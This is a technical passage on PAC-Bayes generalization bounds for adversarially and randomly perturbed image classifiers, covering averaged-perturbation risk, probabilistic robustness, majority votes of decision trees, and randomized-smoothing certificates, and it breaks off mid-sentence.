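The maximum over $B(x)$ makes a robust PAC-Bayes bound computationally demanding. Viallard and colleagues avoid it by drawing each example's perturbations at random from its own distribution $\omega_{x,y}$ over $B(x)$. Real noise also often varies with the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, mention camera noise that is stronger in dark parts of an image and motion blur that depends on an object's speed. An analyst can also centre $\omega_{x,y}$ on the output of an attack.

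For a classifier $h$, let the harmful share of an example be the probability that one random perturbation causes an error:

$$q_h(x,y)=\Pr_{x'\sim\omega_{x,y}}[h(x')\ne y].$$

The averaged risk is the error probability when one perturbation is drawn for each fresh example. The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of several independent draws causes an error. Since $n$ already stands for the number of training examples, let $k$ be the number of draws. All $k$ draws are harmless with probability $(1-q_h)^k$, so

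$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[q_h(x,y)\big],\qquad A_k(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[1-(1-q_h(x,y))^k\big].$$

Viallard and colleagues define both risks for the majority vote, but the definitions work for any fixed classifier.

### The ordering of the risks

For $1\le k\le k'$,

$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(h)\le A_k(h)\le A_{k'}(h)\le R_{\mathrm{rob}}(h).$$

It is enough to check this for a single example and then take expectations. The averaged-max loss is $1-(1-q_h)^k$, which equals $q_h$ when $k=1$ and never decreases as $k$ grows. If $q_h=0$, this loss is zero, so it is at most the robust loss. If $q_h>0$, some point of $B(x)$ causes a misclassification, so the robust loss is 1, and the averaged-max loss is at most 1 because it is a probability.

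The three risks can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of every ball and $\omega_{x,y}$ is uniform. The averaged risk is 0.001. The averaged-max risk is $1-0.999^{100}\approx0.095$ with 100 draws and about 0.63 with 1,000 draws. The robust risk is 1, because every ball contains a point that the classifier gets wrong.

With enough draws, the averaged-max risk approaches the probability that $q_h>0$. For uniform noise and a network with continuous scores, this limit is the robust risk, apart from ties between classes, because a misclassified point has misclassified neighbours. But the number of draws needed can be impractically large. For example, if a linear decision boundary passes halfway between the centre and the edge of an $\ell_2$ ball in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the part of the ball beyond the boundary holds less than $10^{-190}$ of the volume,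 yet an attacker can reach it by moving straight towards the boundary. The boundary would have to pass within about 6% of the radius from the centre for a random perturbation to cross it once in a thousand draws.

An upper bound on averaged risk is therefore not an upper bound on robust risk, though a lower bound does carry over because robust risk is at least as large. In the 0.1% example, a certificate that averaged risk is at most 0.01 would be correct even though an attacker could fool the classifier on every input. Ordinary networks come close to this extreme. Wang and colleagues tested a residual network at $\varepsilon=16/255$ on CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly when unperturbed. It stayed correct on 97.21% of uniformly random perturbations and on none of the images under AutoAttack.

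Measured values can appear to break the rule that averaged risk is at most worst-case risk. In one experiment by Viallard and colleagues, the averaged risk was 0.263 and the "robust" risk was 0.245, but the second number came from an attack and so was only a lower estimate of the worst-case risk.

### The total variation inequality

To get from averaged risk to robust risk, one needs a term for how much worse the worst perturbation is than a random one. Let $\Delta$ be the distribution of randomly perturbed examples $(x',y)$, and let $\Pi$ be the distribution of worst-case examples $(x^*,y)$, where $x^*$ maximizes the loss over $B(x)$. The averaged risk is the probability of the event $h(x')\ne y$ under $\Delta$, and the robust risk is the probability of the same event under $\Pi$. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign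 to any one event. Hence

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(h)\le R_{\mathrm{avg}}(h)+\mathrm{TV}(\Pi,\Delta).$$

Viallard and colleagues use this inequality to argue that a guarantee on averaged risk also gives some guarantee on robust risk. The inequality is correct, but it implies that the distance is at least $R_{\mathrm{rob}}-R_{\mathrm{avg}}$. In the 0.1% example, the distance is therefore at least 0.999, so the right-hand side is at least 1 and the inequality gives no information. For the residual network above, the distance on the tested images is at least 0.97.

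The distance also depends on how one chooses $x^*$ when several points tie for the maximum. When no perturbation of an example causes an error, every point of the ball ties, so $x^*$ can be a random draw from $\omega_{x,y}$ and the distance is zero. On a vulnerable example, $x^*$ can be a random draw from the harmful points only, and its distance from an ordinary draw is then $1-q_h$. Averaging over examples gives a total distance of at most $R_{\mathrm{rob}}-R_{\mathrm{avg}}$. No choice of $x^*$ can make the distance smaller, so the best choice makes it equal to $R_{\mathrm{rob}}-R_{\mathrm{avg}}$.

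The distance can thus be small if few examples are vulnerable, or if the vulnerable ones are misclassified under most of the sampled perturbations, as might happen when $\omega_{x,y}$ concentrates around the output of a strong attack. It approaches 1 when nearly every example is vulnerable but only in a tiny part of its perturbation ball, as is usual for a network without adversarial training.

Mustafa and colleagues object that the distance is "very hard to estimate in practice" and conclude that the approach gives no guarantee on robust risk for new data. The calculation above supports them, because the smallest possible distance and the averaged risk add up to the robust risk, so estimating that distance is no easier than estimating the robust risk. Estimating it from data requires $x^*$ for each image, which brings back the maximum that the averaging was meant to avoid, and $\Pi$ changes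 whenever the classifier does. Comparing two finite samples of images directly doesn't work either, since they will usually have no image in common and so appear to be at distance 1.

The formula that Viallard and colleagues give for the distance, $\mathbb E_{\Delta}\big[\tfrac12|\Pi/\Delta-1|\big]$, is valid only if $\Pi$ puts no probability where $\Delta$ has none. If the two distributions do not overlap at all, the formula gives 1/2 instead of 1, and the inequality can fail.

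### Probabilistic robustness

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a target between the average and the worst case. They fix a tolerance $\rho$ and count an example as an error only if its harmful share exceeds $\rho$:

$$R_\rho(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[q_h(x,y)>\rho\big].$$

They argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events, since adversarial examples seem to occupy regions of small volume. In the 0.1% example, $R_\rho$ is 1 for any tolerance below 0.001 and 0 for any tolerance of 0.001 or more. Many papers use "probabilistic robustness" in an older sense, to mean the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. The average of this probability over all examples is one minus the averaged risk.

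Bounds on the two averaged risks do give guarantees of this intermediate kind. By Markov's inequality, $R_\rho\le R_{\mathrm{avg}}/\rho$. If averaged risk is at most 0.02, then at most 20% of examples have a harmful share above one tenth. Averaged-max risk gives more, because an example with $q_h>\rho$ fails at least one of $k$ draws with probability above $1-(1-\rho)^k$:

$$R_\rho(h)\le\frac{A_k(h)}{1-(1-\rho)^k}.$$

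With $k=100$ and $\rho=0.01$, the denominator is 0.63, so an averaged-max risk of at most 0.10 means at most 16% of examples have a harmful share above 1%. Reaching the same conclusion from averaged risk would require a bound of 0.0016.

Probabilistic robustness can be achieved with very little loss of accuracy. Robey and colleagues study two Gaussian classes, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an $\ell_2$ ball, and compare the best linear classifier under $R_\rho$ with the best possible clean risk. For any fixed $\rho \in (0, 1/2]$, the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension $d$ grows, but in the worst case, $\rho=0$, it doesn't vanish. The difference comes from the geometry of the ball. A linear classifier classifies at least 99% of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ correctly exactly when it is correct under every perturbation up to some smaller radius, which is about $0.04\varepsilon$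 in 3,072 dimensions. The 99% requirement reduces accuracy so little because it is equivalent to protection against a much weaker attacker.

For deep networks, Robey and colleagues train on the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of sampled perturbations, a quantity that finance calls conditional value at risk (CVaR). Their CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon=8/255$, as percentages of all test images, include these:

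| Training | Unaltered images | Random perturbations | Correct on at least 99% of perturbations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The probabilistically robust network is the best of the three against random perturbations and the worst under attack.

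Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a different ranking in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models. They conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and does so more than methods designed for the purpose. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel and $\rho=0.01$, probabilistic robustness was 98.0% for PGD training, 94.9% for training on uniform noise and 92.6% for CVaR training. But these scores cover only the images that each network classifies correctly without perturbation. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives approximate scores over all images of 82% for PGD training, 89% for uniform noise, 83% for CVaR and 85% for an ordinary network. These scores are the relevant ones here because a risk bound counts every image. At four times the radius, PGD training beats noise training on both scores.

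In the benchmark, the PGD-trained network kept 46% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the networks trained on uniform noise and with CVaR fell to 0%. The CVaR network had seemed partly robust under 20 steps of PGD, with 33% accuracy, but a different attack reduced that to zero.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) explicitly targets robustness to random noise. It derives a lower bound, in terms of a KL divergence, on the probability that a classification stays correct under the noise. Expanding the divergence shows that the bound is Markov's inequality applied to the cross-entropy under the noise. Since a misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2$, the share of perturbations that cause misclassification is at most the average cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The training procedure generates adversarial examples but gives the most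 harmful ones the least weight, to correct for sampling them too often. In the paper's experiments, this procedure improved robustness to random noise.

### What the tolerance does for learning

Robey and colleagues also argue that tolerating a few harmful perturbations reduces the data needed for learning. They construct a class of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs on the order of $\log(1/\rho_0)$ examples, while learning with any tolerance from $\rho_0$ to $1-\rho_0$ needs a constant number. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the claim without limiting it to this class, saying that the sample complexity "is the same as ERM", where ERM is ordinary minimization of training error.

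The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that minimizing training error works, given enough data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that this guarantee fails for worst-case robustness, because for some classes with finite VC dimension a learner can succeed only by returning a classifier from outside the class. Raman, Subedi and Tewari proved the same for $R_\rho$ at every tolerance in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022), even with uniform noise on ordinary balls and a VC dimension of at most 1.

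The construction starts with $m$ inputs whose balls do not overlap. Every classifier in the class is wrong on a share of exactly $\rho$ of each ball, which is the most the tolerance allows. Each classifier also has a few tiny error regions of its own, which raise the error above $\rho$ in the balls that contain them. These balls differ between classifiers, so all $2^m$ patterns of robust error occur, although the class can't label even two points in all four ways.

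Minimizing training loss can fail because the loss jumps suddenly at $\rho$. Raman and colleagues show that it works if the loss rises gradually, for example as $\min(q_h/\rho,1)$. That function is the CVaR of the 0-1 loss, so the quantity that Robey and colleagues use for training is easier to learn than the one they want to control. Relaxing the comparison also helps, because a learner can match the best classifier at a stricter tolerance $\rho^*<\rho$ with a sample size that grows roughly as $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$.

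None of this prevents a PAC-Bayes certificate for $R_\rho$. The loss $\mathbf 1\{q_h(x,y)>\rho\}$ meets the conditions of Maurer's theorem, whatever the VC dimension.

### Random corruption and deliberate attackers

Averaged risk is the right target for noise that nobody has chosen, such as sensor noise, provided $\omega_{x,y}$ resembles the real noise. Even a small harmful share can cause frequent errors when the noise is redrawn often. If a camera takes 30 frames a second with fresh noise in each, a harmful share of 0.001 means an error about every 33 seconds on average.

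Averaged-max risk suits an attacker who can only guess. Wang and colleagues describe unsophisticated attackers who try random noise by brute force, where $k$ is the number of tries. If 1% of perturbations are harmful, such an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 tries. Raman and colleagues describe a "lazy adversary" who fixes a distribution in advance and draws from it once, which corresponds to averaged risk.

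When the noise distribution is unknown, Wang and colleagues propose using the worst distribution in a plausible set. The resulting risk lies between averaged risk and robust risk. It equals robust risk if the set contains every distribution, including those that put all their probability on a single point. In practice, they search for a bad distribution by training a small network to generate the noise. On the residual network mentioned above, this lowered accuracy from 97% to 76%.

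The search for the most damaging noise, like an attack, may miss the worst case. Noise that can depend on the image should do at least as much damage as noise that cannot, because the first kind includes the second as a special case. Yet in one set of runs, accuracy was 84% under the image-dependent noise and 73% under the independent noise. The search for image-dependent noise had therefore missed the worst case, so its result understates the risk.

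Robust risk is the relevant quantity when an attacker can search the ball, with gradients or by any other method, because the attacker needs only one harmful point. Random sampling can't rule out such a point. If 4,603 random perturbations of an image all leave the prediction correct, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 0.1% of perturbations are harmful, but the ball may still contain one that an attacker would find.

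## PAC-Bayes bounds on averaged-perturbation risk

Viallard and colleagues prove one PAC-Bayes bound for averaged risk and another for averaged-max risk. Both apply to a majority vote $H_Q$ over voters $h$ with outputs between −1 and 1. The vote's own 0-1 loss is awkward to work with: it jumps when the average output crosses zero, and it is not an average of losses that the voters have individually. They therefore apply the linear loss, mentioned earlier for single voters, to the vote's average output. For a perturbed input $x'$ with label $y$, this is

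$$L_Q(x',y)=\tfrac12\Big(1-y\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[h(x')]\Big).$$

When the vote is wrong, $y\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[h(x')]$ is at most zero, so the linear loss is at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an error is then at most twice the expected linear loss. Let $\bar R_{\mathrm{avg}}(Q)$ be the expected linear loss under one random perturbation and $\bar A_k(Q)$ the expected value of the largest linear loss among $k$ of them. Then

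$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(H_Q)\le2\,\bar R_{\mathrm{avg}}(Q),\qquad A_k(H_Q)\le2\,\bar A_k(Q).$$

If every voter outputs exactly −1 or 1, the linear loss is just the share of the voting weight that is wrong.

### The bound on averaged risk

The analyst draws $k$ perturbations for each of the $n$ training examples and averages the linear loss over all $nk$ perturbed examples. With $k=1$, the perturbed examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the ordinary theorem applies as it does to clean data. With $k>1$, the copies of one image are not independent. Treating all $nk$ examples as independent would make the budget about $k$ times too small. For 5,000 images with 100 perturbations each, this would mean claiming 500,000 independent observations.

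To handle the dependence, Viallard and colleagues use a theorem that Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, proved for dependent data in general. Draw a graph with one node for each data point and an edge between any two points that depend on each other. Then colour the nodes so that connected nodes never share a colour, which makes each colour a set of independent points. The fractional chromatic number $\chi^*$ is the smallest number of colours that suffices, where a node may divide itself among several colours. For $N$ data points, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all posteriors at once, the empirical error $\hat e_Q$ and the true error $e_Q$ satisfy

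$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e_Q\|e_Q)\le\frac{\chi^*}{N}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{N+\chi^*}{\delta\chi^*}\right].$$

$N$ dependent points count as $N/\chi^*$ independent ones. Ralaivola and colleagues apply the theorem to learning a ranking from pairs of items, where the 999,000 ordered pairs formed from 1,000 items count as only 500 independent pairs.

For perturbed images, the graph consists of $n$ separate clusters, each with $k$ nodes that are all connected to one another. Each cluster needs $k$ colours, and the clusters can all use the same $k$, so $\chi^*=k$. Substituting this and $N=nk$ gives the bound of Viallard and colleagues:

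$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat{\bar R}_{\mathrm{avg}}(Q)\,\big\|\,\bar R_{\mathrm{avg}}(Q)\big)\le\frac1n\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}\right].$$

The number of perturbations has cancelled. (Their paper defines the KL term with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, which must be a slip, since the theorem they apply uses $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$.)

The proof shows why $k$ drops out. One colour contains the first perturbation of every image, another the second, and so on, so each colour is a sample of $n$ independent examples. The usual argument gives an equally strong bound for each colour, and averaging these $k$ bounds gives a bound of the same strength. More perturbations give a less noisy estimate of the loss on these $n$ images, but they add no information about other images. In the extreme case, whether a perturbation causes an error depends only on the image, so 100 perturbations of an image give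 no more information than one. The theorem makes no assumption about how similar the perturbations are, so it must also hold in this case.

The same result follows without graph theory. For one voter, the linear loss averaged over the $k$ perturbations of an image lies between 0 and 1, and the averages for different images are independent, so Maurer's theorem applies with $n$ observations. This argument gives a slightly smaller logarithmic term, $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$. With 5,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, the term is 7.9 instead of 11.5, a negligible difference after division by 5,000.

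### The bound on averaged-max risk

The chromatic theorem covers averages over data points, and averaged-max risk contains a maximum. Treating each image and its perturbations as a single observation still works, however. For one voter, take the largest linear loss among the $k$ perturbations of an image. These maxima are independent across images, and the square-root form of the ordinary theorem gives

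$$\bar A_k(Q)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\max_{j\le k}\tfrac12\big(1-y_i\,h(x'_{ij})\big)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $x'_{ij}$ is the $j$-th perturbation of image $i$. Each voter has its own worst perturbation here, so the first term can be much larger than the vote's loss, as in the earlier example of three voters with separate weak spots.

Evaluating that term takes a separate loss for every voter on every perturbation. Viallard and colleagues therefore offer a looser form that uses the vote's own largest loss and adds a penalty for disagreement. For image $i$, let $\rho_i^h$ put all its probability on the perturbation that is worst for voter $h$, and let $\pi_i$ be any distribution over the $k$ perturbations that is the same for all voters. Then

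$$\bar A_k(Q)\le\hat{\bar A}_k(Q)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\mathrm{TV}(\rho_i^h,\pi_i)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The derivation replaces each voter's worst perturbation with a random draw from $\pi_i$. Since the losses lie between 0 and 1, this changes a voter's expected loss by at most the total variation distance. All voters are then evaluated on the same draw, so their average loss on it equals the vote's linear loss, which is at most its maximum over the $k$ perturbations.

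The distance between $\rho_i^h$ and $\pi_i$ is one minus the probability that $\pi_i$ gives to the voter's worst perturbation. The penalty is therefore smallest when $\pi_i$ always picks the perturbation that is worst for the largest share of the voting weight, and it then equals one minus that share. This is zero when all voters have the same worst perturbation. But the penalty does not depend on how much the losses differ. If half the voters have losses of 0.0301 and 0.0300 on two perturbations, and the other half have the same losses in reverse, the penalty is 1/2, although swapping the perturbations changes no loss by more than 0.0001.

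### Why the perturbation distribution comes first

Both theorems assume that the analyst has fixed the distribution of perturbations before using the bound's data. This distribution may depend on the image, the label and the prior, but not on the posterior $Q$. The proofs start from a single voter, chosen in advance, and compare its average loss on the sample with its expected loss on new data. An attack on the posterior vote uses all the voters and their weights under $Q$. If the perturbations came from such an attack, a voter's loss on one training image would depend on $Q$, and through $Q$ on all the other training images, so its losses would no longer be independent. Attacking each voter separately would avoid this problem, because each perturbation would depend only on one voter and one example.

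For this reason, Viallard and colleagues compute their bounds with attacks on the prior vote $H_P$. The resulting guarantee bounds how often the final vote will be wrong on new images perturbed in that way. It doesn't cover an attacker who has the final vote and searches for its weaknesses.

Their training procedure produces a new prior, with its own perturbation distribution, after each of 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They allow each of the 20 bounds to fail with probability $\delta/20$, so all hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. They can then select an epoch using the same data they use to compute the bound. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 adds $\ln 20\approx3$ to the logarithmic term, or 0.0006 to the budget with 5,000 images. The final voting weights can take a continuum of values, so no such list could include every possible final vote.

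### Votes of decision trees on six image tasks

The experiments use differentiable decision trees, which are much simpler than deep networks. At each branch, a tree computes a weighted sum of a random half of the pixels and converts it into a probability of going left. Each leaf has a score between −1 and 1, and the tree outputs its expected score. The output varies smoothly with the pixels, so gradient attacks work. Viallard and colleagues also test "sign voters", which output only the sign of each tree's score.

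Each task is to distinguish two classes from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The procedure has three stages:

1. On about 7,000 images, train the trees and the prior voting weights, attacking the current vote at every step.
2. On 5,000 other images, keep the trees fixed and adjust the voting weights to minimize the bound, again attacking the current vote.
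3. Attack the prior vote on those 5,000 images, add 100 different random noises to each result, and compute the bound.

The attacks on the current vote in stage 2 do not invalidate the guarantee, because it holds for all posteriors, however one finds them.

The noise in stage 3 is uniform between −0.01 and 0.01 for each pixel. Its Euclidean length over 784 pixels is about 0.16, while the attack radius is 1. The 100 perturbations are therefore slight variants of a single attack, and they do far more damage than 100 random points from the whole ball would. The paper describes no step that moves the perturbations back into the ball after adding noise, so some are probably about 1% too long.

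These results are for sign voters at $\ell_2$ radius 1, with PGD used in both training and testing. The risks were measured on about 2,000 test images per task. "PGD error" is the final vote's error under PGD without the added noise, and the averaged-max columns are for a separately trained vote.

| Task | Averaged risk | Bound | PGD error | Averaged-max risk | Bound with disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
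| MNIST 1 vs 7 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| MNIST 5 vs 6 | 0.045 | 0.157 | 0.057 | 0.055 | 0.227 |
| Top vs pullover | 0.077 | 0.203 | 0.108 | 0.081 | 0.279 |
| Sandal vs ankle boot | 0.086 | 0.227 | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.299 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | 0.111 | 0.360 | 0.148 | 0.129 | 0.442 |
| Coat vs shirt | 0.306 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.319 | 0.847 |

Five of the six bounds on averaged risk are below 0.5, the error of random guessing. The bound for coats and shirts is above 0.5 but non-vacuous, since it is below 1.

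Adversarial training greatly reduces both the averaged risk and its bound. On 1 vs 7, a vote trained without defence had an averaged risk of 0.263 and a bound of 0.577. Training on uniform noise reduced these to 0.151 and 0.355, and training on PGD reduced them to 0.021 and 0.065. Minimizing the bound seems to reduce robustness only slightly, since trees that Viallard and colleagues trained adversarially without stage 2 had a PGD error of 0.027, compared with the 0.028 above.

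### Where the bounds lose tightness

The bounds on averaged risk are 2.5 to 3.5 times the measured risk, and most of this gap comes from the factor of two. The reported bounds must include the factor, because some bounds for undefended votes exceed 1, and the kl inverse alone cannot exceed 1. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) explains that the factor makes the bound especially loose when the voters are weak and their errors compensate for one another. The vote can then be far more accurate than its members, but a bound based only on their average error doesn't reflect this.

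Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) review several alternatives in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*. One limits the vote's risk to four times the probability that two independently drawn voters are both wrong. If each voter errs on 10% of examples, independently of the others, this bound is 0.04, while the factor-of-two bound is 0.20. If the voters always err together, this bound rises to 0.40 and the factor-of-two bound stays at 0.20. Such bounds also apply to averaged risk, which is ordinary risk on a fixed distribution of perturbed images, and Viallard and colleagues propose trying them. The gain might be small under attack, because a perturbation aimed at the whole vote has to fool many trees at once.

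Another option is to avoid the voters' average error. Bastian and colleagues define a distribution over sets of voting weights, draw one set and certify the single deterministic vote it defines. For deep networks, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives a margin bound for a vote that averages over noise in both the weights and the inputs.

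For averaged-max risk, the disagreement term can make the bound vacuous. On 1 vs 7, the bound is 1.389 with real-valued voters and 0.143 with sign voters, while the per-voter form gives 0.136 and 0.137. Since the bound includes an overall factor of two, the disagreement term for real-valued voters must average at least 0.63 per image. A real-valued tree nearly always has a single worst perturbation among the 100, and it differs from tree to tree. A sign voter that is right on all 100 has the same loss on each, so any of them can serve as its worst. Training did nothing to reduce the term because it used only one perturbation per image, which makes the term zero.

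Even the per-voter bound of 0.137 is about twice the averaged-risk bound of 0.065, though the two measured risks are close. Most of this difference arises because the per-voter bound uses a square root, while the averaged-risk bound uses the kl inverse. Without an attack, averaged risk and averaged-max risk are identical, and both votes had a test error of 0.005, yet the bounds were 0.017 with the kl inverse and 0.099 with the square root. The per-voter theorem also holds with the kl inverse, which would reduce its bound from 0.137 to about 0.10 or less.

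### Comparing the bounds with robust risk

Viallard and colleagues conclude that their bounds also give "non-vacuous guarantees on the classical risks", meaning robust risk. They point out that the error under ordinary attacks stays below the bounds. This holds in every row of the table above, but it does not follow from the theorems, because robust risk can be much higher than averaged risk.

Their full results contain counterexamples. They also tested IFGSM, an iterative gradient attack that, unlike PGD, starts from the unperturbed image. Across six tasks, two norms, four defences and two attacks, there are 96 settings with sign voters. In four of them, all with $\ell_2$ radius 1, the IFGSM error is higher than the bound on averaged risk:

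| Task | Defence | Averaged risk | Bound | IFGSM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | None | 0.157 | 0.387 | 0.447 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | Uniform noise | 0.128 | 0.316 | 0.442 |
| Sandal vs ankle boot | Uniform noise | 0.105 | 0.273 | 0.326 |
| MNIST 5 vs 6 | Uniform noise | 0.052 | 0.119 | 0.122 |

The last excess is within sampling error. The other three are at least 0.05, while the standard error with 2,000 test images is about 0.01. An attack can only underestimate robust error, so in these three cases the bound is almost certainly below the robust risk. This does not contradict the theorem, which bounds the averaged risk, and the averaged risk is well below the bound in every row.

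With adversarial training, the bounds stayed above the attack errors, but largely because they are loose. Halving them removes the factor of two and leaves a bound on the linear loss. The halved bound is 0.102 for tops and pullovers, below the PGD error of 0.108, and 0.384 for coats and shirts, below the PGD error of 0.389. A vote bound without the factor of two could therefore be correct for averaged risk and still be lower than the PGD error.

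Some of the attack errors are too low. In the earlier example, the undefended vote on 1 vs 7, the "robust" risk is 0.245, below the averaged risk of 0.263. Plain PGD must have missed harmful perturbations for at least 1.8% of the images, unless the extra errors came from noise that left the ball. PGD follows the gradients of the real-valued trees even when the vote uses sign voters, which may explain part of the gap but not all of it, because real-valued voters show the same reversal (0.255 against 0.276).

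The runs with $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.1 may have another weakness, because PGD started from a random point and took 20 steps of 0.005. These steps move a pixel by at most 0.1 in total, so a pixel that starts in one half of its allowed range can't reach the far edge of the other half. IFGSM starts in the middle of the range and can reach either edge. On the undefended vote for tops and pullovers, PGD caused errors on 59.6% of images and IFGSM on 72.3%.

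A held-out test set allows a stronger statement about attacks on the final vote. The vote is fixed once training ends, so the analyst can attack it directly on fresh images without breaking any independence assumption. For 1 vs 7, the PGD error of 0.028 on about 2,000 test images gives a 95% confidence upper limit of about 0.04 on that attack's success rate on new images. This is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound of 0.065 for attacks on the prior vote, but it too covers only the attack the analyst ran.

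## Certificates from randomized smoothing

A PAC-Bayes bound on robust risk needs a verifier that scales to large networks and succeeds on most draws from the posterior. Randomized smoothing meets both needs by replacing each network with a classifier that returns the class the network is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise is added to the input.

### From noise to a certified radius

Take a network $f$ with fixed weights and choose a noise level $\sigma$. For an input $x$, the smoothed classifier returns

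$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Let $p>1/2$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer at every point closer to $x$ than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where distance is Euclidean and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and the radius is 0.64. No change to this input of length below 0.64 can alter the prediction. (If the analyst also has an upper bound $p'$ on the probability of every other class, the radius is $\tfrac\sigma2(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p'))$, which reduces to the formula above when $p'=1-p$.)

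If an attacker moves the input $x$ by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that $f$ assigns the winning class to at least 90% of the original cloud, so we need to find the $f$ meeting this condition for which the move most reduces that class's probability. Cohen and colleagues show that it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$ and lies $1.28\sigma$ from $x$, with the losing 10% of the cloud on the side toward which $\delta$ points. Under this classifier, the winning class has probability $\Phi(1.28-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ after the move. With $\sigma=0.5$, this is 0.68 for a move of length 0.4 and falls to one half at length 0.64.

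The argument uses no property of the network except $p$. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes the certificate as a function of $p$ alone and calls this the "black-box" property of smoothing. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the linear classifier just described has the same $p$ and changes its answer just beyond $r$. A network whose errors are scattered around the cloud may be robust far beyond its certified radius.

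In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ typically has length about 28, far larger than the perturbations it guards against. A high $p$ therefore requires a network that classifies very noisy images well, and Cohen and colleagues train theirs on images with the same noise. Raising $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $p$ but makes a high $p$ harder to reach. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ was 67% accurate on unaltered images and certifiably correct on 49% at radius 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, it was only 44% accurate on unaltered images but certifiably correct on 12% at radius 3.

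### Estimating the probability

An analyst can only estimate a deep network's class probabilities under noise. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the image to find the most common class. It then runs the network on a larger number $N$ of fresh copies, counts how many receive that class, and computes a lower confidence limit $p$ on the class's probability, valid with probability $1-\alpha$. Using fresh copies avoids a selection effect, since a class can be the most common in the first batch by luck. If $p$ is at most one half, the procedure abstains. With $N=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, about 9,090 copies must receive the class for $p$ to reach 0.9.

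The number of copies sampled limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all $N$ copies agree, the lower limit is $\alpha^{1/N}$. For $N=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$ this is 0.9993, which gives a radius of $3.2\sigma$. With these settings, no image can be certified beyond 1.60 at $\sigma=0.5$ or beyond 0.80 at $\sigma=0.25$, however robust the classifier. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of $4\sigma$ needs about 100,000 copies. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with that many took them 15 seconds on one graphics card.

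*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing. For a fixed number of noisy copies of an image, lowering the chance of a false certificate raises the chance of failing to certify a robust image.

### A loss that dominates the worst case

Mustafa and colleagues build a population certificate from these individual ones. Let $g_W$ be the smoothed version of the network with weights $W$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the attack radius. They define a surrogate loss that counts an example as wrong unless smoothing certifies it:

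$$\tilde\ell_\varepsilon(W,(x,y))=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g_W(x)=y \text{ and the certified radius at } x \text{ is at least } \varepsilon,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As with any verifier, an image without a proof counts as an error, so this loss is never below the worst-case loss of $g_W$. The two losses differ only on images that are robust at radius $\varepsilon$ but whose certified radius is too small.

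Like the worst-case loss, the surrogate meets the conditions of Maurer's theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors at once,

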